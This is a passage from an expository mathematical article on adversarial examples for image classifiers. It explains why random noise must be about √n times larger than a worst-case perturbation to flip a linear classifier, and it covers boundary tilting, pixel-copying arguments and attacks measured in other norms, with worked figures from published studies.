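# Random and worst-case perturbations of linear and quadratic classifiers: the √n gap

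## Two ways to measure how much disturbance a classifier tolerates

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Its robustness is the amount of disturbance an input can tolerate before the assigned class changes. This amount depends heavily on the source of the disturbance. Random noise, like the grain in a photograph, usually has to be large to change the class. A disturbance computed from knowledge of the classifier can be far smaller, and an input altered this way is called an adversarial example. For a classifier with a flat boundary between its classes, the two amounts differ by a factor of order √n, where $n$ is the number of values in an input (3072 for a color image of 32 by 32 pixels).

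### Classifiers, boundaries and risk

An input is a vector $x$ of $n$ real numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. A classifier for two classes, +1 and −1, can be a real-valued function $f$ whose sign gives the label. The label changes at the decision boundary, the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$. The risk is the probability that the sign of $f(x)$ differs from the true label when $x$ is drawn at random from the data distribution.

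Two examples with $n = 2$ are enough for most of what follows. The function $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ is linear because it has the form $w \cdot x + b$, with $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$. Its boundary is a straight line perpendicular to $w$, and each class occupies one side of that line, a region called a half-space in higher dimensions. The function $f(x) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ is quadratic. Its boundary consists of the two diagonals through the origin, with the positive class in the left and right wedges and the negative class in the upper and lower ones. No linear classifier can separate the classes this way, because the positive points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same midpoint as the negative points (0, 1) and (0, −1).

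### The observation of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the shortest change to an image's pixels that makes a network give a chosen wrong label. The exact shortest change is too hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimized a weighted sum of the change's length and the network's loss on the wrong label (a number that falls as the network's confidence in that label rises). They kept every pixel between 0 and 1 and searched over the weighting. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that produced the wrong label and was hard to see. For AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of the phenomenon.

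Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the Euclidean length of the change divided by √n. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, $n$ is 784 and √n is 28. Szegedy and colleagues printed a comparison on these digits that later theory set out to explain. Computed changes with a distortion of about 0.06 brought a linear classifier and a small neural network down to 0% accuracy. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable and still left 51% of the answers correct. (The caption does not name the classifier behind the 51%.)

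Their results for six classifiers give a fuller picture. "Weight decay" in the table is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Classifier (MNIST) | Training error | Average distortion that makes every image wrong | Error under Gaussian noise of 0.1 | Error under Gaussian noise of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 0.062 | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| Linear, moderate weight decay | 10% | 0.1 | 10.1% | 11.3% |
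| Linear, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 0.14 | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0.058 | 0% | 5% |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0.065 | 0% | 4.3% |
| Autoencoder features with a linear layer on top | 0.57% | 0.086 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

The noise columns and the distortion column measure slightly different things. For noise, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the size and counted errors, including images the classifier already got wrong without noise. For computed changes, they fixed the outcome and averaged the size of the changes. The comparison is clearest for the two networks with no training errors, where noise about five times the size of the average computed change altered roughly one answer in twenty.

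Half the models in the table are linear. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) complained that people had read the results as a flaw of deep networks "even though linear classifiers have the same problem". The linear rows are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that Szegedy and colleagues offered at the time, that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" scattered among ordinary inputs much as the rational numbers are among the reals. A linear classifier has no such pockets, because everything beyond its boundary is a single half-space, yet random noise still rarely gets there.

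### The two measures at a single input

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2017), in *Analysis of classifiers’ robustness to adversarial perturbations*, turned the comparison into a pair of definitions. The worst-case distance at $x$ is the length of the smallest perturbation $r$ that changes the answer:

$$\Delta_{\text{adv}}(x) = \min_{r} \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)\,f(x+r) \le 0.$$

The product is negative when the two signs differ and zero when $x + r$ lies exactly on the boundary, which Fawzi and colleagues count as a change. So the worst-case distance is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier it equals $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$. In the linear example above, the point (3, 4) has $f = 20$ and $\|w\|_2 = 5$, so its worst-case distance is 4, and the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8). In the quadratic example, the point (1, 0) is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx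 0.71$ from the boundary, and the nearest boundary points are (½, ½) and (½, −½).

For random noise, fix a length $\eta$ and draw a perturbation $v$ of that length in a uniformly random direction. The random-noise radius is the length at which the answer changes with a chosen probability $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta_{\text{unif},\varepsilon}(x) = \min \{\eta \ge 0 : \Pr[f(x)\,f(x+v) \le 0] \ge \varepsilon\}.$$

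In their experiments Fawzi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 and tried 500 random directions at each length.

In two dimensions, the radius has a simple formula. Suppose the boundary is a straight line at distance $\Delta$ from $x$. A perturbation of length $\eta$ crosses it only if its angle $\theta$ to the shortest route satisfies $\eta \cos\theta \ge \Delta$, and the share of directions that do so is $\arccos(\Delta/\eta)/\pi$. Setting this share equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a radius of $\Delta / \cos(\pi\varepsilon)$, which exceeds the worst-case distance by 0.05% at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and by 41% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. Random noise in the plane is therefore almost as dangerous as a computed attack at the 1% level, so the two-dimensional case cannot explain the large discrepancy that Szegedy and colleagues saw. Fewer than half of all directions lead across a straight line, however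 long the perturbation. The radius is therefore infinite at $\varepsilon = ½$, and $\varepsilon$ must stay below that value.

The random-noise radius depends on the shape of the boundary, while the worst-case radius depends only on the distance to the boundary's nearest point. In the quadratic example, the boundary is two diagonal lines, each 0.71 from the point (1, 0). At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the random-noise radius at that point is 0.77, compared with 1 for a single straight line at the same distance, because noise can cross either diagonal.

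Averaging each quantity over the data distribution gives $\rho_{\text{adv}}$, the average worst-case distance, and $\rho_{\text{unif},\varepsilon}$, the average random-noise radius. The gap is the random-noise radius divided by the worst-case distance, computed either at one input or from the two averages. Fawzi and colleagues warn against confusing $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ with the margin of a support vector machine, a classifier trained to keep its boundary far from the nearest training points. The margin is the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary, whereas $\rho_{\text{adv}}$ is an average and can be large even when a few inputs lie very close to the boundary.

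The definition of the noise radius changed between versions of the work. In the preprint of the same title, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define it as the largest length at which the answer changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$; the journal version uses the smallest length at which it changes with probability at least $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier, the two definitions agree when $\varepsilon$ lies strictly between 0 and ½, because the probability of a change stays at zero up to the worst-case distance and then rises steadily toward ½, taking each value in between exactly once. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the preprint's definition gives the worst-case distance, while the journal's, read literally, gives zero. Both versions claim that the two measures coincide at $\varepsilon = 0$, but this is true only under the preprint's definition.

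For other classifiers, the probability can rise and then fall as the noise grows. For example, an input can lie at the center of a thin spherical shell that belongs to the other class, with its own class inside and outside. The journal's definition gives the inner radius of the shell, while the preprint's gives infinity because very long perturbations land beyond the shell. The journal's radius can also be infinite if the other class occupies only small pockets, which is why Fawzi and colleagues left out the noise radius for support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel.

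### What counts as a change, and what counts as small

Under these definitions, a perturbation counts whenever it changes the classifier's answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The average worst-case distance and the average noise radius therefore depend on the classifier and the distribution of inputs but not on the true labels, whereas the risk depends on all three. A classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust by these measures, even though it is useless. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls this convention "prediction change" and distinguishes it from two others. Under "corrupted instance", the answer at the perturbed input must differ from the true label of the original input. Under "error region", it must differ from the true label of the perturbed input. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that one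 can rarely check this last condition, because nobody has labeled the perturbed input. All three conventions agree if the classifier is right about the original input and the perturbation is too small to change the true class.

The two measures differ only on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Fawzi and colleagues read Szegedy's measure as the size of the change needed to produce a mistake, so it is zero for these inputs. Their own measure is positive there. It is therefore always at least as large as Szegedy's, and any upper limit they prove on it also holds for Szegedy's.

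The perturbed input also doesn't have to look like data. Fawzi and colleagues let $r$ range over the whole space. Szegedy and colleagues kept pixels between 0 and 1, which can only lengthen the shortest change, but they did not require the result to resemble anything a person might write. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 also pushes about two thirds of all black or white pixels out of the permitted range, unless they are clipped. A short worst-case distance shows that an input with a different answer lies nearby in the space of all inputs, but not whether such an input would ever occur naturally.

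Then there is the word "small", which means nothing without a yardstick. Szegedy and colleagues relied on the eye. Fawzi and colleagues proposed to measure how far apart the classes are in the data. For each of $m$ training examples they take the distance to the nearest example of the other class, and average:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \; \min_{j:\, y(x_j) \ne y(x_i)} \|x_i - x_j\|_2,$$

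where $y(x)$ is the true label. For a classifier that labels all the training examples correctly, $\kappa$ is a ceiling on the average worst-case distance over those examples, because moving an example all the way to its nearest opposite is one sure way to change the answer. They assume that a perturbation no longer than $\kappa/10$ leaves the true class alone, and regard a classifier as not robust if perturbations of that size are enough to change its answer.

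They apply the rule loosely. For telling handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1, $\kappa$ is 0.72, so the threshold $\kappa/10$ is 0.072. A linear support vector machine had an average worst-case distance of 0.08, slightly above the threshold, and they still call it "highly non robust". For airplanes against automobiles, the threshold is 0.039, and their five classifiers had distances between 0.03 and 0.06. The true values may be lower, because their numerical search can overestimate a worst-case distance but never underestimate it. Even so, it seems best to treat $\kappa/10$ as an order of magnitude. The same linear classifier of 4s and 5s had a random-noise radius of 0.97, which is larger than $\kappa$. A random step longer than the typical distance to the other class therefore leaves the predicted label unchanged about 99 times in 100.

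By this measure, the digit perturbations of 2013 were not small. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives distances between classes of 3.03 to 10.18 for 10,000 MNIST images with pixels from 0 to 1. As an average, $\kappa$ cannot exceed the largest of these distances, so $\kappa/10$ is at most about 1.02 for these images. The distortions of 0.058 to 0.065 that defeated the two small networks correspond to Euclidean lengths of 1.6 to 1.8.

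Others measure a perturbation by its largest change to any single pixel, the maximum norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy considered the precision of the pixels the ideal threshold (1/255 of the brightness range for ordinary images), but they allowed much larger changes on MNIST. In a 2015 lecture Goodfellow argued that the maximum norm is also safer, because a Euclidean change of 3.96 is enough to turn a 3 into a natural-looking 7, whereas capping the change to each pixel at 3.96/28 ≈ 0.14 prevents this. Fawzi and colleagues found the comparison unfair, since the perturbations allowed by the per-pixel cap all lie inside the Euclidean ball and fill a vanishing fraction of its volume as $n$ grows. Equal volumes would allow changes of about 0.3 per pixel. They conceded that the maximum norm is probably still better for digits, which are nearly pure black and white, but also constructed pictures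 of a basketball, a soccer ball and an umbrella that differ from one another by less than 0.11 at every pixel, so a per-pixel cap of 0.11 would let one object turn into another.

Classes in real image collections seem to be farther apart than in that example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance, in the maximum norm, from each image to the nearest image of a different class. The smallest distance was three to seven times the perturbation size that experimenters usually allow. SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, fell in this range only after the removal of three noisy or doubly labeled examples out of 73,257. The smallest distance between its training images of different classes was then 0.094, compared with a usual perturbation size of 0.031.

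## Why random noise must be about √n times larger to fool a linear classifier

A linear classifier's answer depends only on how far an input lies along the weight vector $w$. An attacker who knows $w$ can point the whole perturbation in that direction. Random noise spreads its length over all $n$ directions, so only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of it lies along $w$. The noise must therefore be about $\sqrt{n}$ times larger to move the input equally far along $w$. Most of a rigorous proof consists of bounding how much the fraction along $w$ varies.

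### The shortest perturbation

Take $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and an input with $f(x) > 0$ (the other case is a mirror image). A perturbation $r$ changes the value of $f$ by $w \cdot r$, and the answer changes once this amount reaches $-f(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot r$ can't be lower than $-\|w\|_2\|r\|_2$, so $r$ needs a length of at least $f(x)/\|w\|_2$. The perturbation $r = -f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$ has exactly this length and ends on the boundary. This proves the earlier formula for the worst-case distance:

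$$\Delta = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

The component of a perturbation perpendicular to $w$ moves the input parallel to the boundary, so it does not change $f$. In high dimensions, a random perturbation is almost entirely perpendicular to $w$, whereas the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is parallel to $w$.

### The component of random noise along w

The noise is $\eta u$, where $\eta$ is its length and $u$ is a uniformly random unit vector. The classifier's answer changes when the noise moves the input at least $\Delta$ toward the boundary, so the component of $u$ in that direction must be at least $\Delta/\eta$. Because $u$ is uniformly random, its component along any fixed direction has the same distribution as its first coordinate, $u_1$. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average of $u_1^2$ is $1/n$. The typical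 size of $u_1$ is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the noise must have a length of about $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta$ before it typically covers the distance $\Delta$.

Suppose an image has 2500 pixels and every weight is +1 or −1. An attacker who knows the signs can change each pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, which shifts $f$ by 25. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{2500} = 0.5$. Both perturbations have a Euclidean length of 0.5, but the attacker's moves $f$ fifty times as far.

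To find the flip probability, it helps to know one way of producing a random direction: draw $n$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and divide the resulting vector by its length. For large $n$ this length is close to $\sqrt{n}$, so $\sqrt{n}\,u_1$ is nearly the same as $g_1$, which is standard normal. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

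$$\Pr[\text{answer changes}] \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\eta}\right).$$

Setting the right side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $\eta$ gives the random-noise radius. Dividing by $\Delta$ gives the gap:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{unif},\varepsilon}}{\Delta} \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the denominator is 2.33 and the gap is $0.43\sqrt{n}$. The gap is $0.78\sqrt{n}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $0.21\sqrt{n}$ for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$. It depends only weakly on $\varepsilon$ because the probability of a flip falls steeply as the noise gets shorter. With $n = 2500$, noise fifty times as long as the shortest attack changes the answer about 16% of the time, and noise ten times as long changes it about three times in ten million.

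Gaussian noise gives the same result more directly. If every pixel receives independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the change in $f$ is exactly normal with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$, so the flip probability is $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$. The dimension $n$ enters only when we convert $\sigma$ into the length of the whole noise vector, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

### Concentration on the sphere

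A rigorous proof must control the error in the normal approximation, and it does so using the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. The possible noise directions form a sphere of radius 1. If the direction toward the boundary is the north pole, the directions that change the answer are those above height $\Delta/\eta$, which form a spherical cap around the pole. To find the random-noise radius, we find the height at which this cap covers a share $\varepsilon$ of the sphere.

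High-dimensional caps are small. A horizontal slice through the sphere at height $t$ has radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, and its size is proportional to this radius raised to the power $n-2$. On an ordinary globe ($n = 3$), the slice is a circle, and at height 0.1 it is only half a percent shorter than the equator. With $n = 2500$, the radius at that height is still 0.995, but raising it to the power 2498 leaves a slice less than four millionths the size of the equator. Nearly all of the surface is therefore close to the equator, a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

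Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, quote a bound on the share of the sphere that lies farther than $s$ from a given half-sphere, measured along the surface. This share is at most $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,e^{-(n-1)s^2/2}$. On a globe, the band within 0.05 radii of the equator covers 5% of the surface. For $n = 2500$, the bound guarantees at least 94%, and the true figure is nearly 99%. Any direction can serve as the pole, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $w$, whatever $w$ is.

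### The theorem and its proof

Fawzi and colleagues start from a bound on spherical caps in Jiří Matoušek's textbook on discrete geometry. For heights $t$ between $\sqrt{2/n}$ and 1,

$$\frac{(1-t^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{6t\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \Pr[u_1 \ge t] \;\le\; \frac{(1-t^2)^{(n-1)/2}}{2t\sqrt{n}}.$$

They simplify this into a pair of inequalities that hold for every $t$ from 0 up to 1:

$$\tfrac{1}{12}(1-t^2)^n \;\le\; \Pr[u_1 \ge t] \;\le\; 2e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

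(For heights below $\sqrt{2/n}$, they quote a minimum share of 1/12, or 0.083. This is slightly too high in large dimensions, where a cap at the upper end of that range covers only about 0.079 of the sphere. The slip does no harm, since the simplified inequality requires only about 0.011 there.)

The two halves of the theorem come from putting $t = \Delta/\eta$ into these inequalities. The right-hand one says that noise of length $\eta$ changes the answer with probability at most $2e^{-n\Delta^2/(2\eta^2)}$. This equals $\varepsilon$ when $\eta = \sqrt{n}\,\Delta/\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}$, so the random-noise radius is at least that long. The left-hand inequality says that the probability is at least $\frac{1}{12}(1-\Delta^2/\eta^2)^n$. This reaches $\varepsilon$ when $\eta = \Delta/\sqrt{1-(12\varepsilon)^{1/n}}$, so the radius is at most that long. Both statements hold at each input with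 the same constants, and averaging over the inputs gives the result, which is Theorem 5.3 in the preprint and Theorem 2 in the journal version. For every linear classifier and every $\varepsilon$ from 0 up to but not including 1/12,

$$\max\!\left(C_1\sqrt{n},\,1\right)\rho_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{unif},\varepsilon} \;\le\; \tilde{C}_2\,\rho_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; C_2\sqrt{n}\,\rho_{\text{adv}},$$

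$$C_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\varepsilon)}}, \qquad \tilde{C}_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-(12\varepsilon)^{1/n}}}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-12\varepsilon}}.$$

The limit of 1/12 comes from the method of proof. The lower estimate of the cap's size never exceeds 1/12, so it can't guarantee a higher flip probability. Nothing special happens to the classifier at this value, and the normal approximation still works for larger $\varepsilon$ below ½.

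With $n = 2500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the theorem guarantees that the random-noise radius is between 15.4 and 34.3 times the worst-case distance. The simpler constant $C_2$ raises the upper limit to 53.3. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with artificial images of this size (50 by 50 pixels) and report a random-noise radius "at least 15 times larger" than the worst-case distance. That figure is the theorem's lower limit, and the actual ratio is about 21.5, according to the normal approximation.

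One can also calculate the gap exactly. The quantity $\sqrt{n-1}\;u_1/\sqrt{1-u_1^2}$ follows Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, so the exact gap is $\sqrt{1+(n-1)/q^2}$, where $q$ is the value that this quantity exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$. The table compares the results for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Dimension $n$ | Lower bound | Exact gap | Normal approximation | Upper bound ($\tilde{C}_2$) |
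|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0005 | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.46 | 1.36 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| 784 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| 2500 | 15.4 | 21.5 | 21.5 | 34.3 |
| 3072 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 38.1 |

The normal approximation fails in two or three dimensions, since no perturbation shorter than the worst-case distance can change the classifier's answer. It is close at $n = 100$, and its error is negligible for images. The upper bound stays well above the exact value even in high dimensions, because the simplified inequality has the exponent $n$, while the exponent for the cap's true size is roughly $n/2$. Fawzi and colleagues accepted a looser bound to remove the awkward factor $1/(t\sqrt{n})$.

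*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) later extended the √n scaling to attackers confined to a random subspace of dimension $m$, for whom the factor falls to $\sqrt{n/m}$. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) extended the √n scaling to other kinds of noise, under conditions on $w$.

### Measurements on two linear classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues measured both quantities for linear support vector machines on the two earlier tasks. For 4s against 5s, they used 2000 training images, randomly shifted by up to 3 pixels. For airplanes against automobiles, they used 1000 training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The classifiers mislabeled 7.0% and 21.3% of the test images, respectively. Every image had length 1, so the lengths below are also fractions of the image's length.

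| Task | $n$ | Random-noise radius | Worst-case distance | Measured gap | Gaps compatible with rounding | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4s against 5s | 784 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12.1 | 11.4 to 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Airplanes against automobiles | 3072 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 23.5 | 20.8 to 27.0 | 23.8 |

The measured gaps are very close to the predictions, although this is partly luck. The worst-case distances are printed to only one significant digit, so a printed 0.04 could be anything between 0.035 and 0.045. A safer check is to use the formula to calculate the worst-case distances from the noise radii, which have two digits. This gives 0.081 and 0.039, which round to the printed values.

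The formula holds for every linear classifier, so the agreement is mainly a check on the measurements and provides little evidence about support vector machines in particular. The numerical search for the shortest perturbation evidently came close to finding it here. With 500 random directions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each noise radius is estimated from only about five directions that change the classifier's answer. This estimate is rough for a single image, but the average over the training set is much steadier.

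### The same gap for robust and fragile classifiers

The gap depends only on $n$ and $\varepsilon$, not on $w$, $b$ or $x$, so every linear classifier has the same gap at every input that is not on the boundary. We therefore can't use the gap to distinguish a robust linear classifier from a fragile one. The gap also doesn't determine the worst-case distance. For an accurate classifier, the limits on that distance depend on the data.

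*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a task with a very robust solution. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half contains random values between 0 and 1, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half and give nearly equal weight to every pixel on the right. The smallest change that reaches its boundary turns the entire right half mid-gray, which is clearly visible and has length 35. The gap for $n = 10{,}000$ is 43, so random noise needs a length of about 1500 to change the answer in 1% of trials. This noise typically changes each pixel by 15, when the range from black to white is 1.

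We can just as easily construct a fragile classifier with the same gap. Suppose some pixels are black in every image, as the corners are in most collections of handwritten digits, and a classifier gives them no weight. Let $z$ be a vector of length 1 that involves only these pixels, and replace $w$ with $w + kz$. Because $z \cdot x = 0$ for every image in the collection, the values of $f$ and the accuracy stay the same. But the length of the weight vector grows from $\|w\|_2$ to $\sqrt{\|w\|_2^2 + k^2}$, and the worst-case distance shrinks by the same factor. If $k$ is ten times $\|w\|_2$, the worst-case distance and the random-noise radius both shrink by a factor of about ten. For the classifier of 4s and 5s, this change would reduce the worst-case distance from 0.08 to 0.008 and the random-noise radius from 0.97 to 0.097, and the gap would still be 12.

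Tanay and Griffin call this "boundary tilting", and they show that the chosen direction needn't be completely unused. In one of their calculations, the data vary in two directions, and the variance in the second is a millionth of that in the first. Turning the weight vector toward the second direction, from 9 degrees to 81 degrees, changes only 0.2% of the answers but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tilts a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s in this way, using the outer pixels that the digits never reach, so that small perturbations along the added direction can fool it.

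A large gap is thus compatible with any level of robustness to attacks. Tilting matters in practice because training can cause it. In experiments with support vector machines, Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularization (too small a penalty on large weights) let the boundary tilt along directions of low variance. The resulting classifier overfitted the training data and was easy to attack.

### Copying every pixel

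People often take the √n in the formula to mean that high-dimensional inputs are easier to attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued similarly in 2014 that if an attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction, the effect on $f$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin objected that $w \cdot x$ also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, so the attack's effect does not grow relative to $w \cdot x$.

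Suppose we replace every pixel of an image with a $k$ by $k$ block of identical pixels. The dimension grows from $n$ to $k^2n$, and the length of the image grows by a factor of $k$. To adapt a linear classifier to the larger images, we divide each weight by $k^2$ and assign the result to every pixel in the corresponding block. The classifier then computes the same value $f(x)$ as before, but its weight vector has length $\|w\|_2/k$, because each original weight now contributes $k^2$ squares of size $w_i^2/k^4$. The worst-case distance is therefore $k\Delta$. It grows by the same factor as the image's length, so the relative worst-case distance doesn't change.

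The random-noise radius behaves differently. By the formula it is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{k^2n}\;\cdot k\Delta}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)} = k^2\,\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\Delta}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is $k^2$ times the original radius and, relative to the image, $k$ times. The reason is ordinary averaging. The classifier in effect averages the $k^2$ copies of each pixel, and independent noise in the copies partly cancels. An attacker shifts all the copies together, and nothing cancels.

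For the classifier of 4s and 5s, doubling the side of each image would increase $n$ from 784 to 3136. If the images were scaled back to length 1, the worst-case distance would stay at 0.08, while the random-noise radius would rise from 0.97 to 1.94. The gap would double from 12 to 24, entirely because the classifier would tolerate more random noise.

No other linear classifier can use the extra pixels to become more robust, because averaging its weights within each block preserves the value of $f$ on every enlarged image and never lengthens the weight vector. Training a linear support vector machine on enlarged images gives equal weights within each block, because the weight vector is a weighted sum of training images whose pixels are identical within each block. Its robustness then carries over exactly if the penalty on large weights is adjusted for the new scale.

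Tanay and Griffin tested a similar construction. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. A perturbation of the same relative size would have had length 33 in the large images. The perturbation per pixel therefore barely changed, even though the dimension grew more than fiftyfold.

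Shafahi and colleagues proved a corresponding result for classifiers of any kind. Suppose that, for every classifier, at least a given share of the original digits have an adversarial example within a certain distance. Then, for every classifier of the enlarged digits, at least the same share have one within $k$ times that distance. The converse also holds, so the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the side of the image. But their ordinarily trained neural networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, doubling the side of the images roughly doubled the perturbation needed to fool the network, as the theorem would suggest. They concluded that the weakness of the ordinary networks came from training. They also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the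 same dimension (3136 and 3072), and found the photographs far more vulnerable with either kind of training.

Copied pixels add no new information, however, whereas a higher-resolution photograph contains new detail. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, consider the pixel-copying evidence inconclusive because the setting is so simple. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and attacked a range of neural networks at each size. The distortion needed for a fixed rate of successful attacks fell steadily as the resolution rose, including for networks designed to be robust. They leave open whether this is caused by the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. The copying argument is a proof for linear classifiers, but only when the added dimensions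 copy existing pixels.

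## Other norms, correlated noise and attacks inside a random subspace

The √n gap for linear classifiers depends on three assumptions: lengths are Euclidean, the noise favors no direction, and the attacker can use every direction. With other norms or other noise, the gap can be of order $n$, or it can stay close to 1 however large $n$ is. An attack limited to a small random part of the input is between random noise and the full attack in strength.

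### Changing every pixel by the same amount

Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\eta$, so the perturbation has length at most $\eta$ in the maximum norm. (The literature usually writes ε for this limit, but here ε is the probability that noise changes the answer.) If $f(x)$ is positive, the attacker lowers $f$ most by subtracting $\eta$ from every pixel with a positive weight and adding $\eta$ to every pixel with a negative weight. This perturbation is $-\eta\,\text{sign}(w)$, where $\text{sign}(w)$ replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Changing pixel $i$ lowers $f$ by $\eta|w_i|$, so the whole perturbation lowers $f$ by $\eta\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case distance in the maximum norm is therefore $|f(x)|/\|w\|_1$.

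Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to argue that the attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels. If the average absolute weight is $a$, the shift is $\eta a n$. They called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in tiny changes to an image. They tried the attack on logistic regression, a linear classifier that also outputs a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel moved by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They considered this a fair test because people can still easily read the altered digits.

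If coin tosses decide the signs instead, most of the changes cancel, as in the earlier example with 2500 pixels. The variances of the terms $\pm\eta w_i$ add up to $\eta^2\|w\|_2^2$, so the typical shift is $\eta\|w\|_2$. The noise is weak because $\|w\|_2$ is usually much smaller than $\|w\|_1$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy mention only that the average shift is zero, which would not be enough to make the noise harmless, since large positive and negative shifts can also average to zero. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is $\sqrt{n}$ if all weights have the same absolute value, and 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

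The difference also affects training. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a neural network on digits with random changes of $\pm\eta$, attacks still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. Training on attacked digits reduced the figure to 17.9%. For logistic regression, they could write the effect of such training as a formula. The attack reduces $y f(x)$, which is positive when the answer matches the true label $y = \pm 1$, by exactly $\eta\|w\|_1$. Training on the worst case therefore minimizes the average of

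$$\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,\eta\|w\|_1 - y\,f(x)}\right),$$

which favors weights with a small sum of absolute values. (The formula in their paper multiplies $\eta\|w\|_1$ by $y$ as well, which gives it the wrong sign for the class −1.)

### Uniform noise in other norms

The maximum norm is one end of a family. For $p \ge 1$, the $\ell_p$ norm of a perturbation is $\|r\|_p = (\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$. It is the Euclidean length for $p = 2$ and the sum of the absolute changes for $p = 1$, and it approaches the maximum norm as $p$ grows, which is why that norm has the label $p = \infty$. Each $p$ has a partner $p'$ with $1/p + 1/p' = 1$, so 2 is its own partner and 1 is the partner of ∞. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the shift $|w \cdot r|$ to $\|w\|_{p'}\|r\|_p$, and some perturbation always attains this limit. The worst-case distance in the $\ell_p$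 norm is therefore

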